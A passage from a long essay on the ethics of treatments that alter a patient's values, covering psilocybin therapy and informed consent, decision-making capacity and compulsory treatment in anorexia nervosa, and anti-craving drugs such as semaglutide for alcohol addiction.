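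Kerr-Gaffney's team found that volunteers given psilocybin reported more change in their values than those given placebo. Volunteers rated the change since their session from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased), and after twelve weeks the average was about 0.5 in both psilocybin groups and 0.1 on placebo. People reported accepting themselves more, appreciating life more and caring more about others. But almost anyone can tell psilocybin from a placebo, and people who have had an extraordinary experience are likely to say it changed them when a researcher asks. The team also measured empathy and social responsibility before and after the dose, and the groups did not differ on those scales. The volunteers may have changed in ways those scales don't capture, or they may mainly have come to believe that they had changed.

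Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, cites a patient who became vegetarian after treatment for depression and remained so. He also describes a trial for smokers who had tried to quit an average of seven times before. Many of those who succeeded later said that quitting was one of the least important results. In an early pooled analysis that Jacobs cites, 18 per cent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 per cent said for the worse.

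### Choosing with values that may not last

The Dutch Parkinson's patient had lived with and without stimulation before he chose between them, but Nadia can't try out life after psilocybin before deciding whether to take it. Laurie Paul argues that this kind of ignorance prevents us from deciding in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be for us. She calls an experience transformative if it is both epistemically transformative, meaning nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative, meaning it changes what a person cares about. Her main example is becoming a parent, but she also uses the example of becoming a vampire. A vegan can't imagine a vampire's pleasure in blood, and if she became a vampire, she would no longer judge that pleasure as a vegan.

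Say Nadia now values a busy teaching career at 10 and a quiet, contemplative life at 2, and the treatment might swap these numbers. If she then leaves her school to run meditation classes, the outcome is worth 2 by her present values and 10 by her later ones. Even if she knew exactly how likely her values were to change this way, she still wouldn't know which number to use.

Jacobs applies the argument to informed consent, which he thinks has two functions. Consent gives a doctor permission to do something that would otherwise violate the patient's rights, and it helps the patient choose a treatment that fits her values. He thinks a well-prepared patient can give valid permission for psilocybin. But she can't work out whether it fits her values, so her consent isn't fully informed in the usual medical sense.

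The ethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti reply that we accept people's consent to marriage, new jobs and ordinary psychotherapy, though nobody can fully imagine those beforehand either. Villiger finds the comparison weak because psychotherapy changes people over months, and they can stop if they dislike how it is changing them, whereas a single psychedelic session can change someone in an afternoon.

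Villiger's own reply is that Nadia already knows she doesn't want to stay as she is. She can't imagine the experience, but she can use evidence about other patients instead. He cites a meta-analysis in which 57 per cent of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45 per cent recovered, and reviews that found no serious lasting harm from the drugs. He concludes that someone in deep distress can rationally choose the treatment. He thinks most smokers have less reason to take the risk and should usually try more predictable treatments first.

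This is persuasive about Nadia's depression, but response rates measure symptoms, and a patient can recover from depression and still acquire values that her earlier self would have hated. The figures come from small, carefully supervised trials that excluded people at risk of psychosis. Jacobs also mentions a trial for treatment-resistant depression in which three participants showed suicidal behaviour.

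Nadia could also ask people who have had the treatment. She can't learn from them what it is like, any more than a childless person can learn from parents what parenthood is like. But if she has heard of people losing their sense of self, she will be less frightened when it happens to her. Villiger adds that testimony might also shape her experience, since psychedelics seem to amplify expectations. If former patients all describe meeting a loving presence, she may be more likely to meet one too. Former patients who are glad that their values changed may also, like Graham, be judging the change by their new values.

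A better reply appeals to Nadia's higher-order preferences about what sort of outlook to have. Paul allows that a person can choose a transformative experience in order to discover who she will become. Nadia may not be so adventurous, but she wants to stop seeing everything as pointless, and she can authorise that change with values she holds now. This covers much of what psilocybin might do for her, including making her kinder to herself, but not a new belief in cosmic consciousness, unless she has considered that possibility and decided she would accept it in order to get well.

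### Comfort and truth

The philosopher Chris Letheby, one of Timmermann's co-authors, asks whether psychedelic therapy works by giving patients a comforting delusion. If Nadia recovers only because she now believes that a loving mind pervades the universe, and no such mind exists, her doctors have relieved her suffering by misleading her. Letheby answers that the benefit comes mainly from changes in how patients see themselves, which don't require any supernatural belief.

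In Timmermann's survey, however, people who moved further from materialism also gained more in wellbeing. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* (2024) connects wellbeing among past users with idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. These findings are correlations. Feeling better may make it easier to believe that the universe is benign, or a beautiful session may cause both the belief and the relief. Timmermann and colleagues also suggest that the benefit may come from loosening rigid beliefs, whatever replaces them. The new beliefs are not always comforting, either. The people interviewed for *Navigating groundlessness* were dealing with distress after psychedelic experiences had upset their picture of reality.

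"Delusion" is also too strong a word for panpsychism or idealism, which some philosophers defend with arguments. But Nadia would come to hold such a view through a feeling of revelation, which can accompany a false belief as easily as a true one, so she would have little reason to trust it. The same goes for a sudden conviction that her brother abused her or that her marriage is a sham, which could do far more damage than a new theory of consciousness. Insights about herself are easier to test. If she comes away believing that her pupils liked her, for example, she can ask them.

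Jerotic worries that psilocybin gives people less time than antidepressants do to absorb a change. On the coherence account, speed alone wouldn't make Nadia's new outlook inauthentic, but she would need to connect it with values she has kept, such as her old delight in how matter is put together. A therapist can help her do this during integration, but could also persuade her of a connection that doesn't exist.

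### The therapist's influence and enhanced consent

In Timmermann's survey, people who felt more emotionally in step with the rest of their group moved further from materialism, and this effect depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. The researchers did not measure what the organisers or other participants believed, so they can't tell how much people picked up beliefs from one another. They suggest that participants in clinical trials may also pick up beliefs from the staff.

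A therapist has more influence than a fellow guest at a retreat. She prepares Nadia for the session, sits with her while she is most suggestible, and helps her interpret the experience afterwards. If the therapist nods warmly when Nadia mentions oneness but looks blank when she mentions chemistry, Nadia may learn which interpretation is welcome. A sceptical therapist could just as easily talk her out of an experience that mattered to her. The safest course is for therapists to ask open questions, keep their metaphysical views to themselves, and encourage patients to put off major decisions for some weeks. Trial teams could also record sessions for outside review and survey therapists' beliefs to see whether patients come to share them.

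Nadia should know about this influence before she agrees to treatment. Smith and Sisti propose an enhanced consent process in which clinicians tell patients that they may feel they have lost themselves, may become more open or spiritual, and may owe part of the benefit to these changes. Smith and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum would also let prospective patients talk to former ones. Timmermann and colleagues think researchers and clinics may have a duty to mention possible changes of belief. Villiger wants doctors to explain that personal change is part of how the treatment works. Letheby's question may be a reason for them to be careful not to present a change of worldview as necessary for recovery.

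As with DBS, a written record of the patient's values before treatment would help, and Nadia could reread hers three months later with someone close to her. Her clinicians should also tell her that the estimates are poor. They can say that some people report lasting changes in values, that most of them welcome the changes and a few don't, and that nobody can predict which group she would join.

### Approval in late 2026

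Clinics may soon have to put this into practice outside trials. Switzerland, Australia and Canada already let psychiatrists use psychedelics in some cases with special permission. In the United States, Compass Pathways announced on 9 November 2026 that it had completed its application to market psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). The application rests on two positive phase 3 trials and an earlier phase 2 trial, with more than 1,000 participants in total (Psychiatric Times, 2026, *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*). Nearly 600 of them took part in the second phase 3 trial, and *Compass Pathways reports six‑month data confirming durable profile of COMP360* (Pinching, 2026) relays the company's announcement that the benefit lasted for 26 weeks.

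This would be the first classic psychedelic the FDA has approved. Compass had expected a decision within one or two months under a fast-track voucher scheme, but Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the scheme, while a government spokesperson said it was continuing. An ordinary review takes ten to twelve months. After approval, the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states would have to reschedule the drug before anyone could sell it. Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reports that the non-profit Usona Institute has also applied for approval, to treat the larger group of people with major depression, though Usona declined to comment.

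Unnamed sources told Psychedelic Alpha that Usona and the FDA were already designing a safety programme to govern how clinics use Usona's drug. Such a programme could require clinics to warn patients about changes in outlook and to ask about them at follow-up. Patients' answers would also begin to show how common these changes are in ordinary care.

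## Anorexia nervosa: when the illness is part of what the patient values

Nadia wanted to stop being depressed, whatever else psilocybin might do to her, but many people with anorexia nervosa do not want to recover. They eat so little that they become dangerously thin, they are terrified of gaining weight, and they may see treatment as an attempt to take away something they are proud of. Psychiatrists call such symptoms ego-syntonic, meaning the patient experiences them as part of herself and endorses them. Daniel's gambling was not ego-syntonic, because he wanted to be rid of it.

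In *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, Evans, citing the philosopher Jennifer Radden, describes two values that patients often express: that being thin matters more than anything, even staying alive, and that starving oneself is an achievement. These may fit some of a patient's other values and clash with the rest. In an example from *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, a strict diet suits someone who has always pushed herself to extremes, but following it may mean neglecting friends, faith or a career she also cares about.

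Doctors can often settle a conflict of values by compromise. Evans describes Diane, an artist with bipolar disorder, who stopped taking lithium because it dulled her experience of colour. Her psychiatrist accepted this on condition that a friend prompted her to get short-term medication whenever she was becoming hypomanic. They could agree because both wanted to control the hypomania. A patient with anorexia who would rather die than gain weight shares no such aim with a doctor who wants her to gain it.

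### Why patients who refuse food can pass the tests

In a study published in 2006, Jacinta Tan, a psychiatrist and ethicist, and her colleagues interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients the MacCAT-T, a structured interview based on the four-abilities model of decision-making capacity. According to Grisso and Appelbaum's summary in *Appreciating Anorexia* (2006), the patients generally understood the illness, reasoned about treatment without difficulty and accepted that they had a disorder. Yet some knew they might die and said they would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting.

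Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, reports that all ten patients counted as competent on the MacCAT-T, although two clearly failed to appreciate their situation. Vollmann (2006), in *But I Don't Feel It*, finds this surprising. The test seemed too lenient with anorexia, but in studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia it had identified more patients with limited competence than doctors had by their own judgement.

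Tan's team attributed this to "pathological values", meaning values that the illness had altered, since the tests do not assess a patient's values.

Ten patients are too few to show how often this happens, and the results of a larger study were mixed. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites work by Elzakkers and colleagues on 70 women, who on average were 27 and had been ill for nearly nine years. On the MacCAT-T, 43 had full capacity and 25 had diminished capacity. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 did not. Many patients therefore failed the test, and it found full capacity in slightly fewer women than the clinicians did, though the two methods may have picked out different women.

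Doctors disagree about whether patients with anorexia in general have the capacity to make decisions. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed physicians who treat eating disorders. In Japan, 23 per cent thought that these patients lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, compared with 32 per cent in the United Kingdom and 35 per cent in the United States. In an earlier survey of psychiatrists, *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72 per cent agreed that a refusal of treatment comes from the illness and doesn't fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality. Some doctors apparently think that a patient can have capacity even when her refusal doesn't fully reflect what she truly wants.

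### The real self and the illness in the chair

Patients often think so too. Tony Hope, Tan and two colleagues interviewed 29 women in treatment for anorexia in the south of England. The researchers didn't ask about authenticity or identity, but almost all the women talked about a real self and how the illness related to it. The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011) quotes a 36-year-old who described a constant battle between her anorexia and "the real me". Harcarik and colleagues quote another patient, who remembered wanting very much to eat some melon her mother had brought to the hospital. When the time came to eat it, her hands shook and she wanted to throw the bowl across the room.

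Hope's team concluded that someone who refuses treatment may be in conflict even if she doesn't say so at the time, so clinicians shouldn't simply accept the refusal. But they denied that calling the illness inauthentic is enough to show that she lacks capacity or to justify overriding her refusal. They would look for a conflict that persists over repeated conversations. That is sensible, because these women may have learnt to talk about a real self in treatment, where staff often encourage such talk.

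In externalisation, a therapist teaches the patient to treat anorexia as something separate from her, for instance by asking whether a choice comes from her own taste or from the eating disorder. Some therapists use an empty chair to represent the disorder and point to it when they think the disorder is speaking. In family-based treatment, externalisation also helps parents be strict about food while staying loving towards their child.

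For *Externalizing your eating disorder*, Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 patients aged 17 to 34 at a Dutch clinic about externalisation, which means treating the illness as separate from oneself. One patient said of her eating disorder, "Without it I don't exist", while others experienced theirs as alien, and several had changed their minds as they got better. Most found externalisation helpful but difficult. It relieved some of the guilt, and some patients had lost track of which thoughts were their own and wanted help sorting them out.

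But almost half took it as an attack on them as people, and about half said that staff or relatives had wrongly blamed the illness for things they themselves wanted. One patient was furious that her parents, who had learnt the method at the clinic, would say "just let her talk" because they thought it was only the eating disorder speaking. Many patients also said that being corrected made the illness take over for a while, whether or not the correction was right.

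Voswinkel and colleagues think this can amount to testimonial injustice, in which a listener disbelieves someone because of prejudice about people like her. They accept that clinicians and families can't always tell what comes from the illness, and that saying nothing could harm the patient. They recommend finding out how she sees the illness before treating it as separate from her. Checking her claims where possible would also help. For example, if she refuses cheese and says she has hated it since she was six, her mother will know whether that is true.

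These interviews don't show whether externalisation improves recovery. Hope's team left open whether patients who separate themselves from the illness do better, and if they do, it may be because the separation is easier for people who are already recovering.

### Four repairs to the capacity test

Philosophers and clinicians have proposed several additions to the standard tests. We can apply them to Mei, the student who for three years valued thinness above her friends and her degree. Suppose she is 21 and will probably die within weeks unless doctors feed her through a tube. She says she knows that she is ill and may die, and that she would rather die than gain weight. She has said the same at every meeting for a month, and she passes the standard tests.

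**Where the value came from.** On Tan's approach, an assessor would ask whether Mei's devotion to thinness comes from her illness. The devotion began when she fell ill, and *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* points out that such values tend to fade when the disorder does, so the assessor would override her. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood is different because his faith isn't a symptom. Evans stresses that the two are otherwise very alike, since both would die for a lasting commitment central to who they are.

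The weakness of this approach is that it relies so heavily on the diagnosis. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that assessors already reason in a circle, presuming that patients lack capacity because they have anorexia. And if Mei had fallen ill at 12 and were now 40, she might have no earlier adult values to compare with her current ones.

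An assessor could test capacity by checking whether a patient's values fit together, since Pugh and colleagues propose such coherence as a mark of authenticity. Suppose Mei has always admired discipline, regards hunger as its purest form, and has come to think of her friends as self-indulgent. Her values fit together, so the assessor would probably let her refusal of treatment stand, unless the test also required a good explanation of how thinness came to outrank everything else.

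Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, calls this the problem of tyrannical coherence. A feeling can control someone's decisions even if it fits the rest of her attitudes and nothing about its origins is suspicious. Gough would therefore count a decision as autonomous only if the person can resist any given feeling's influence on it. If Mei couldn't resist her fear of fatness, her refusal wouldn't count as autonomous. But it is hard to find out whether someone could resist a fear she doesn't want to resist.

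Hawkins thinks the purpose of assessing capacity is to find people who are less able than most to look after their own interests. She would keep the four abilities and add a prudential test. A patient who has all four would still lack capacity if there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own good, and she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Assessors would consider, from the patient's own point of view, how happy she is likely to be, how much she could engage with the people and projects that matter to her, and how much she would suffer. The decision would remain hers unless several trained people agreed that she met both conditions.

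They would probably override Mei's refusal. Voswinkel and colleagues cite research in which 46 per cent of patients recovered fully, about a third improved and 20 per cent remained chronically ill. Mei is young, has been ill for only three years, and has friends and a degree to go back to. If she were 45, had been ill for decades and had gained nothing from repeated treatment, Hawkins thinks it would often be unclear that refusing was a mistake, and the refusal would then stand.

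The words "her own point of view" are difficult to apply because Mei, as she is today, would hate being a healthy weight. Assessors can call her future good only by relying on how she would see it after recovery. Nadia similarly had two sets of values by which to judge the same future. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, suggest reading Hawkins's proposal as a test of the true self. On that reading, an assessor who overrides Mei is treating the recovered Mei as the real one.

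**Whether she is able to value.** Harcarik and colleagues would examine an ability instead of judging the values themselves. It has four parts:

1. having values that bear on the decision;
2. being able to access them;
3. being able to reason with them, for example by deciding which matters more;
4. being able to act on the result.

A depressed patient who doesn't care what happens to her may fail the first part. Someone so afraid of needles that she can't think about anything else may fail the second. Patients who keep swinging between accepting and refusing treatment have trouble with the third, and the patient who wanted the melon failed the fourth. To find incapacity, an assessor would need to show that the impairment is substantial and comes from some dysfunction of the brain or mind.

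Mei has settled priorities and acts on them, so her refusal would probably stand. A longer conversation might change that, for example if she admitted to lying awake wishing she could eat.

| Added test | Would assessors override Mei? | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the value | Yes | Evidence that she valued thinness this highly before she was ill |
| Coherence | Probably not | A clash with other values that she still holds |
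| Prudential mistake | Probably | Decades of illness and poor prospects |
| Ability to value | Probably not | Signs that she wants to eat but can't, or keeps changing her mind |

The ability to value is the most respectful of these tests, because nobody has to decide whether thinness is worth dying for. But a patient may pass it more easily the more completely the illness has taken her over, because she has less left to be in conflict about. Hawkins's test is easier to defend for someone like Mei, who has a good chance of recovery but only weeks to live if she doesn't eat, provided that assessors admit they are judging what would be good for her. Hawkins's test is also the easiest to abuse. Paul Appelbaum has argued that anyone proposing a new criterion should show that different assessors would reach the same judgment with it and wouldn't label competent people incapable. Harcarik and colleagues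 concede that they have no such data, and Hawkins says that her own proposal needs more research before anyone uses it.

### Deep brain stimulation aimed at a value

Pugh and colleagues note that DBS for anorexia may be meant to change a patient's values, beliefs or emotional responses. The trials so far have been small. In one published in 2017, a Toronto team stimulated a brain region involved in mood in 16 patients who had been ill for an average of 18 years. Over a year, their average body mass index rose from 13.8 to 17.3, still below the healthy range, and their depression and anxiety eased. In a later Oxford pilot targeting the nucleus accumbens, three of seven patients had a marked fall in eating-disorder symptoms. Neither trial had a separate control group. Weight gain also doesn't show whether a patient has stopped valuing thinness or has only become less afraid of food.

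Two of the Toronto patients asked for their devices to be removed or switched off, for unclear reasons. A patient who asks for this may have found the treatment useless or unpleasant, or she may want to stop it because she is gaining weight.

Consent is difficult before surgery too. A patient whose illness is wholly ego-syntonic will refuse, and nobody could justify forcing experimental brain surgery on her. The people who volunteer presumably already want to change in some way, so the trials can't show how stimulation would affect someone who doesn't. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, an ethical framework for this research, recommends that someone independent assess each volunteer's capacity with a standard tool and then explore her motives, hopes and expectations in depth. Exploring her motives matters because she may want to lose her misery but keep her low weight. Researchers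 could ask whether she would still want the operation if it left her heavier and content with her weight. If that idea horrifies her, she has not consented to the change they hope to produce.

Once stimulation begins, Pugh and colleagues would encourage the patient to reflect on the changes, both with the device on and with it off, and to decide over time which ones she embraces. This would give her more say than a single decision by her doctors, but she would need to be well enough to go without stimulation safely for an hour or two.

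### Forced feeding and its limits

Doctors already override some refusals by feeding patients through a tube, if necessary while staff hold them down. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (Yan, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found involuntary treatment in 13 to 44 per cent of admissions for anorexia. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) points to research suggesting that patients often face coercion even without a formal order.

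The case for forced feeding is strongest for young patients. Adults are presumed to have capacity, whereas someone under 18 may have to show it, and malnutrition can permanently damage growth. Some patients may also feel less guilty about eating if they had no choice, and some are grateful later. The harms Yan and colleagues list are the patient's distress, her loss of autonomy, and damage to her trust in her parents and clinicians. Damaging that trust is a practical harm as well as a moral one, because she will need those people to help her keep eating after the tube comes out. Only three of the 40 papers they reviewed were empirical, so doctors have very little evidence about how the harms and benefits compare.

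For adults in England, the most disputed cases go to the Court of Protection, which decides for people who lack capacity. In 2012 a judge authorised force-feeding E, a 32-year-old former medical student, although she had signed a document refusing it. In 2020 another judge found that a 28-year-old woman, AB, lacked capacity to decide about tube feeding, but ruled that feeding her under restraint was not in her best interests. The court reached a similar conclusion about a woman known as Patricia in 2023. In 2025, after her family asked the court to reconsider, a different judge lifted the earlier orders, which reopened the possibility of treating her against her wishes.

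In these cases the finding of incapacity gave the decision to the judge, and the outcome depended on what the judge thought treatment could still achieve. The judges weighed much the same things as Hawkins would, but only after taking the decision away from the patient. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) discusses the case of Pam, who argued her position eloquently. One observer was surprised at how hard the psychiatrists found it to explain why she lacked capacity, and wondered whether any patient with anorexia could be found to have it. The article replies that the illness can disrupt thinking about food and weight while leaving a person's judgement in other matters fairly intact. That may well be right, but an assessor should have to show that it is true of each patient.

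### "Terminal anorexia" and assisted death

In 2022 the American physician Jennifer Gaudiani and her colleagues proposed a category, "terminal anorexia", for a small group of patients with severe and enduring illness. They argued that these patients should have access to assisted dying wherever it is legal. Gaudiani had prescribed lethal drugs to two such patients.

*First, do no harm*, a reply, objects that people with anorexia can often list the risks of refusing treatment without appreciating that the risks apply to them, and that malnutrition itself affects the brain. It also criticises the reliance on local psychiatrists who may know little about eating disorders. Defenders of the label answer by citing Elzakkers's study, in which most of the women had full capacity. That is a fair reply to the claim that no patient has capacity, but the women were assessed on decisions about treatment,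 and their results don't show that a patient at the very end of a long illness has the capacity to choose death.

The word "terminal" is also a problem. American laws on assisted dying require a doctor to find that the patient will die within six months. Someone starving from anorexia may meet that condition only because she refuses food, so her prognosis depends on a decision whose validity is in doubt. A person with advanced cancer can't change her prognosis by agreeing to eat. Defenders can reply that some patients have tried treatment for decades and that another admission would bring only more suffering. This can be a good reason to stop forcing treatment on them, but it doesn't show that they couldn't recover.

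*Assisted death in eating disorders* (Roff and Cook-Cottone, 2024) reviews published literature and government reports and identifies at least 60 people with eating disorders who had an assisted death between 2012 and 2024. Doctors justified these deaths by describing the illness as incurable or terminal and the request as voluntary. Decision-making capacity was reported as adequate in 95 per cent of the cases that could be analysed, but without details of how it was assessed. Most of the government reports contained too little information even to verify the psychiatric diagnosis.

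This means that nobody outside the consulting room can check whether the patients had capacity, though it doesn't prove that they lacked it. Roff and Cook-Cottone cite studies in which doctors frequently disagreed about the competence of psychiatric patients who asked to die, and modest evidence that clinicians tend to overestimate capacity. Of all the patients who sought assisted death in Oregon in 2022, doctors referred only three for a psychiatric opinion. Dutch law lets patients turn down treatments they find unacceptable and still qualify for assisted death, which matters a great deal in anorexia because its central symptom is refusing treatment.

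On the sliding scale of capacity that Roff and Cook-Cottone apply here, a patient might have shown enough capacity to refuse a hospital admission but not enough to authorise her own death. If a doctor stops force-feeding a woman after twenty years, she can still change her mind the following week. Before prescribing lethal drugs, a doctor should at least record who assessed the patient's capacity, by what method, how often and over how many months, and whether anyone assessed it when she was better nourished.

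## Addiction: removing a craving the person does not want

People with anorexia often defend the illness against doctors who want to treat it, whereas many people with an addiction ask for help getting rid of a desire. Colin, a 52-year-old postman, has drunk most of a bottle of whisky nearly every night since his divorce. He has promised his daughter he will stop, and he means it, but by nine in the evening he is usually at the off-licence. A drug that took away the craving would apparently give Colin what he already wants, so of all the treatments that change what people want, it should be the least likely to do harm.

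### Three addicts and one drug

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) describes three people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict craves it but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this wish to act on a particular desire a second-order volition. The willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires he should act on.

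An anti-craving drug would help an unwilling addict like Colin act as he wants to. It would remove a desire that the willing addict endorses. According to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, if the willing addict's craving ever lost out to a desire to abstain, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back, so he would presumably stop taking the tablets. Losing a dangerous desire might help the wanton live longer, but on Frankfurt's theory it would not make him freer, because he has no second-order volition for his behaviour to match.

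Frankfurt also thinks it matters how the match comes about. He writes, in a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, that a person can feel unfree if he realises that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". If Colin asks his doctor for a drug because he wants to stop craving whisky, the result is partly his own doing. Other people lose the desire to drink by accident. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) imitate a gut hormone that curbs appetite, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Gray (2026), in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit*, reports on an American survey that included 368 current or former users. Nearly half of those who drank when they started the drug said they had cut back within three months. Some had probably wanted to for years, and could make the change their own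 by deciding to keep it, but others may have lost a pleasure they had no wish to give up.

### When the person's judgment shifts too

Colin doesn't seem to be going to the shop against his will. He checks that he has cash, and he avoids the nearest off-licence because his daughter's friend works there. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks such planning is a problem for the usual view of addiction, because a relapse can take hours or days if someone has to find the money and then the drug. He argues that the best explanation is that the person has come to judge that, all things considered, he ought to take the drug. Richard Holton calls this a judgment shift.

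According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Neil Levy on Addiction* (2014), Levy explains the shift through the brain's dopamine system, which links pleasures with signs that they are available, such as the sight of a needle or a dealer. Addictive drugs disrupt this system, so that such a sign can make the drug seem far more valuable than it is, and the addict in a sense "forgets" what he believed about his health and family. In *How Addicts Lose Control*, Levy concludes that addicts keep control of their behaviour but lose control of the states of mind that direct it.

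If that is right, Colin is an unwilling addict in the morning and close to a willing one in the evening. His morning and evening judgments conflict as much as his two levels of desire do. Frankfurt's description still fits people who think they are making a mistake even as they pour the drink. But for someone like Colin, a useful drug would have to keep his judgment steady, and he might sincerely refuse it if his doctor offered it in the evening.

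### Why a preference can reverse without new information

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains such reversals by the way people discount rewards they have to wait for. On his account, the value of a reward rises slowly while it is far off and steeply once it is close:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what the reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay, k measures how impatient the person is, and V is what the reward is worth to him now. Suppose k is 1 per day, a drink on Saturday is worth 50 to Colin, and the better health he would have on Tuesday if he didn't drink is worth 100.

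| When Colin compares them | Drink | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Five days before the drink | 50/6 = 8.3 | 100/9 = 11.1 |
| Two days before | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| With the drink in front of him | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

Colin prefers health until Thursday, then prefers the drink, although he has learned nothing new. If he discounted both rewards by the same percentage for each day of delay, his preference would never reverse. In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, published on the Brains Blog, the philosopher Nora Heinzelmann proposes using discounting to predict when a weak-willed person's preferences will change.

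If a drug cuts the value of the drink to 20, Colin prefers health both five days before (11.1 to 3.3) and at the moment of choice (25 to 20). A weaker drug that cut it only to 30 could also help. Colin would still give in when the drink was in front of him, but he would prefer it for only the last seven hours instead of the last two days, and he could more easily arrange to spend seven hours at his daughter's house.

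A drug that dulled every reward equally would not help. If it cut the value of the drink to 20 and of health to 40, Colin's preference would still reverse on Thursday, and he would enjoy everything less. An anti-craving drug therefore has to reduce the appeal of drinking more than the appeal of what he would gain by staying sober.

The model doesn't explain why Colin may be tempted when he passes a pub but not when he passes a church, even if a drink is equally near in time. It also leaves out that he may drink to quiet his loneliness. Psychiatric News' *Oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption* reports researchers' warning that their results may not apply to people who drink more for relief than for reward. The model treats his promise to his daughter as another quantity of reward, though he may think he ought to keep it even if he doesn't look forward to doing so.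 Nor can the model show why his preference on Monday should have authority over his preference on Saturday.

### Blocking, replacing and quietening

Naltrexone occupies the brain's opioid receptors without activating them. Heroin therefore has little or no effect on someone taking naltrexone, and alcohol is less rewarding, because it gives pleasure partly by releasing the body's own opioids. Methadone and buprenorphine activate the same receptors, but slowly and steadily. They prevent withdrawal, reduce craving and weaken the effect of any heroin the patient also takes. A patient on methadone still depends on an opioid but no longer needs to find heroin every few hours, and that need may be the part of his addiction he most wanted to lose.

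GLP-1 drugs appear to act earlier, on how strongly the reward attracts the person. Schifano, De Luca and colleagues (2026) review the psychiatric effects of these drugs and describe laboratory research in which activating GLP-1 receptors reduced the brief surges of dopamine that follow a cue but left the background level largely unchanged. If the same happens in Colin, seeing the off-licence might no longer shift his judgment.

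*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of semaglutide for alcohol addiction so far. The Copenhagen trial randomly assigned 108 people with obesity and alcohol use disorder who wanted treatment to semaglutide or placebo for 26 weeks, and offered everyone cognitive behavioural therapy. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. That fell by roughly 12 days on semaglutide and 8 on placebo, and craving also fell more on semaglutide.

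For comparison, Klausen and colleagues cite an analysis in which long-acting naltrexone prevented only about 1.2 heavy drinking days a month. They estimate that doctors would need to treat 4.3 people with semaglutide for one more to drop two levels on a scale of drinking risk, compared with seven or more for approved drugs, though the true number for semaglutide could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30. Participants wore blindfolds and headphones during the injections so that they couldn't tell whether they were getting semaglutide or placebo, but many must have guessed from the nausea or weight loss. Five people in the placebo group dropped out after getting semaglutide on prescription. A blood marker of drinking also fell on semaglutide and not on placebo, so the benefit didn't appear only in what participants reported.

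An American trial comes closer to testing what happens to people who aren't asking to change. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, recruited 48 people who were neither seeking treatment nor trying to drink less. Over nine weeks of low doses, those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks when they drank, but they drank on just as many days. Such people are not all willing addicts, since someone can dislike a craving without seeking help, and everyone in the trial had agreed to take a drug that might weaken theirs.

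Researchers don't yet know how the drug produces these effects. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that heavy drinking and everyday craving fell in a 50-person trial of semaglutide tablets. The trial's main measure was craving in response to alcohol cues in the clinic, which did not fall significantly more than on placebo. This counts somewhat against the idea that the drug works by weakening the craving that cues trigger, though the researchers measured cue craving with a single question. In Copenhagen, people on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more, but in the tablet trial drinking fell even though the two groups' weight changes did not differ significantly.

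Eli Lilly's large trial of tirzepatide, a related drug, should finish around the end of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ozempic may be reshaping the brain, scientists say* (2026). No regulator has yet approved these drugs for treating addiction, so a doctor who prescribed semaglutide for Colin's drinking would be prescribing it off-label.

### Whether other wants fade as well

The same Inquirer article reports that some people taking GLP-1 drugs describe less pleasure, less motivation and less interest in hobbies or sex. Nadolsky, Kessel and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide*, describe three women who felt flat or lost interest in exercise and other activities on the highest dose. All three improved on a lower dose, one with the help of an antidepressant. Another later raised her own dose because her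 weight loss had stalled, and her lack of motivation quickly returned.

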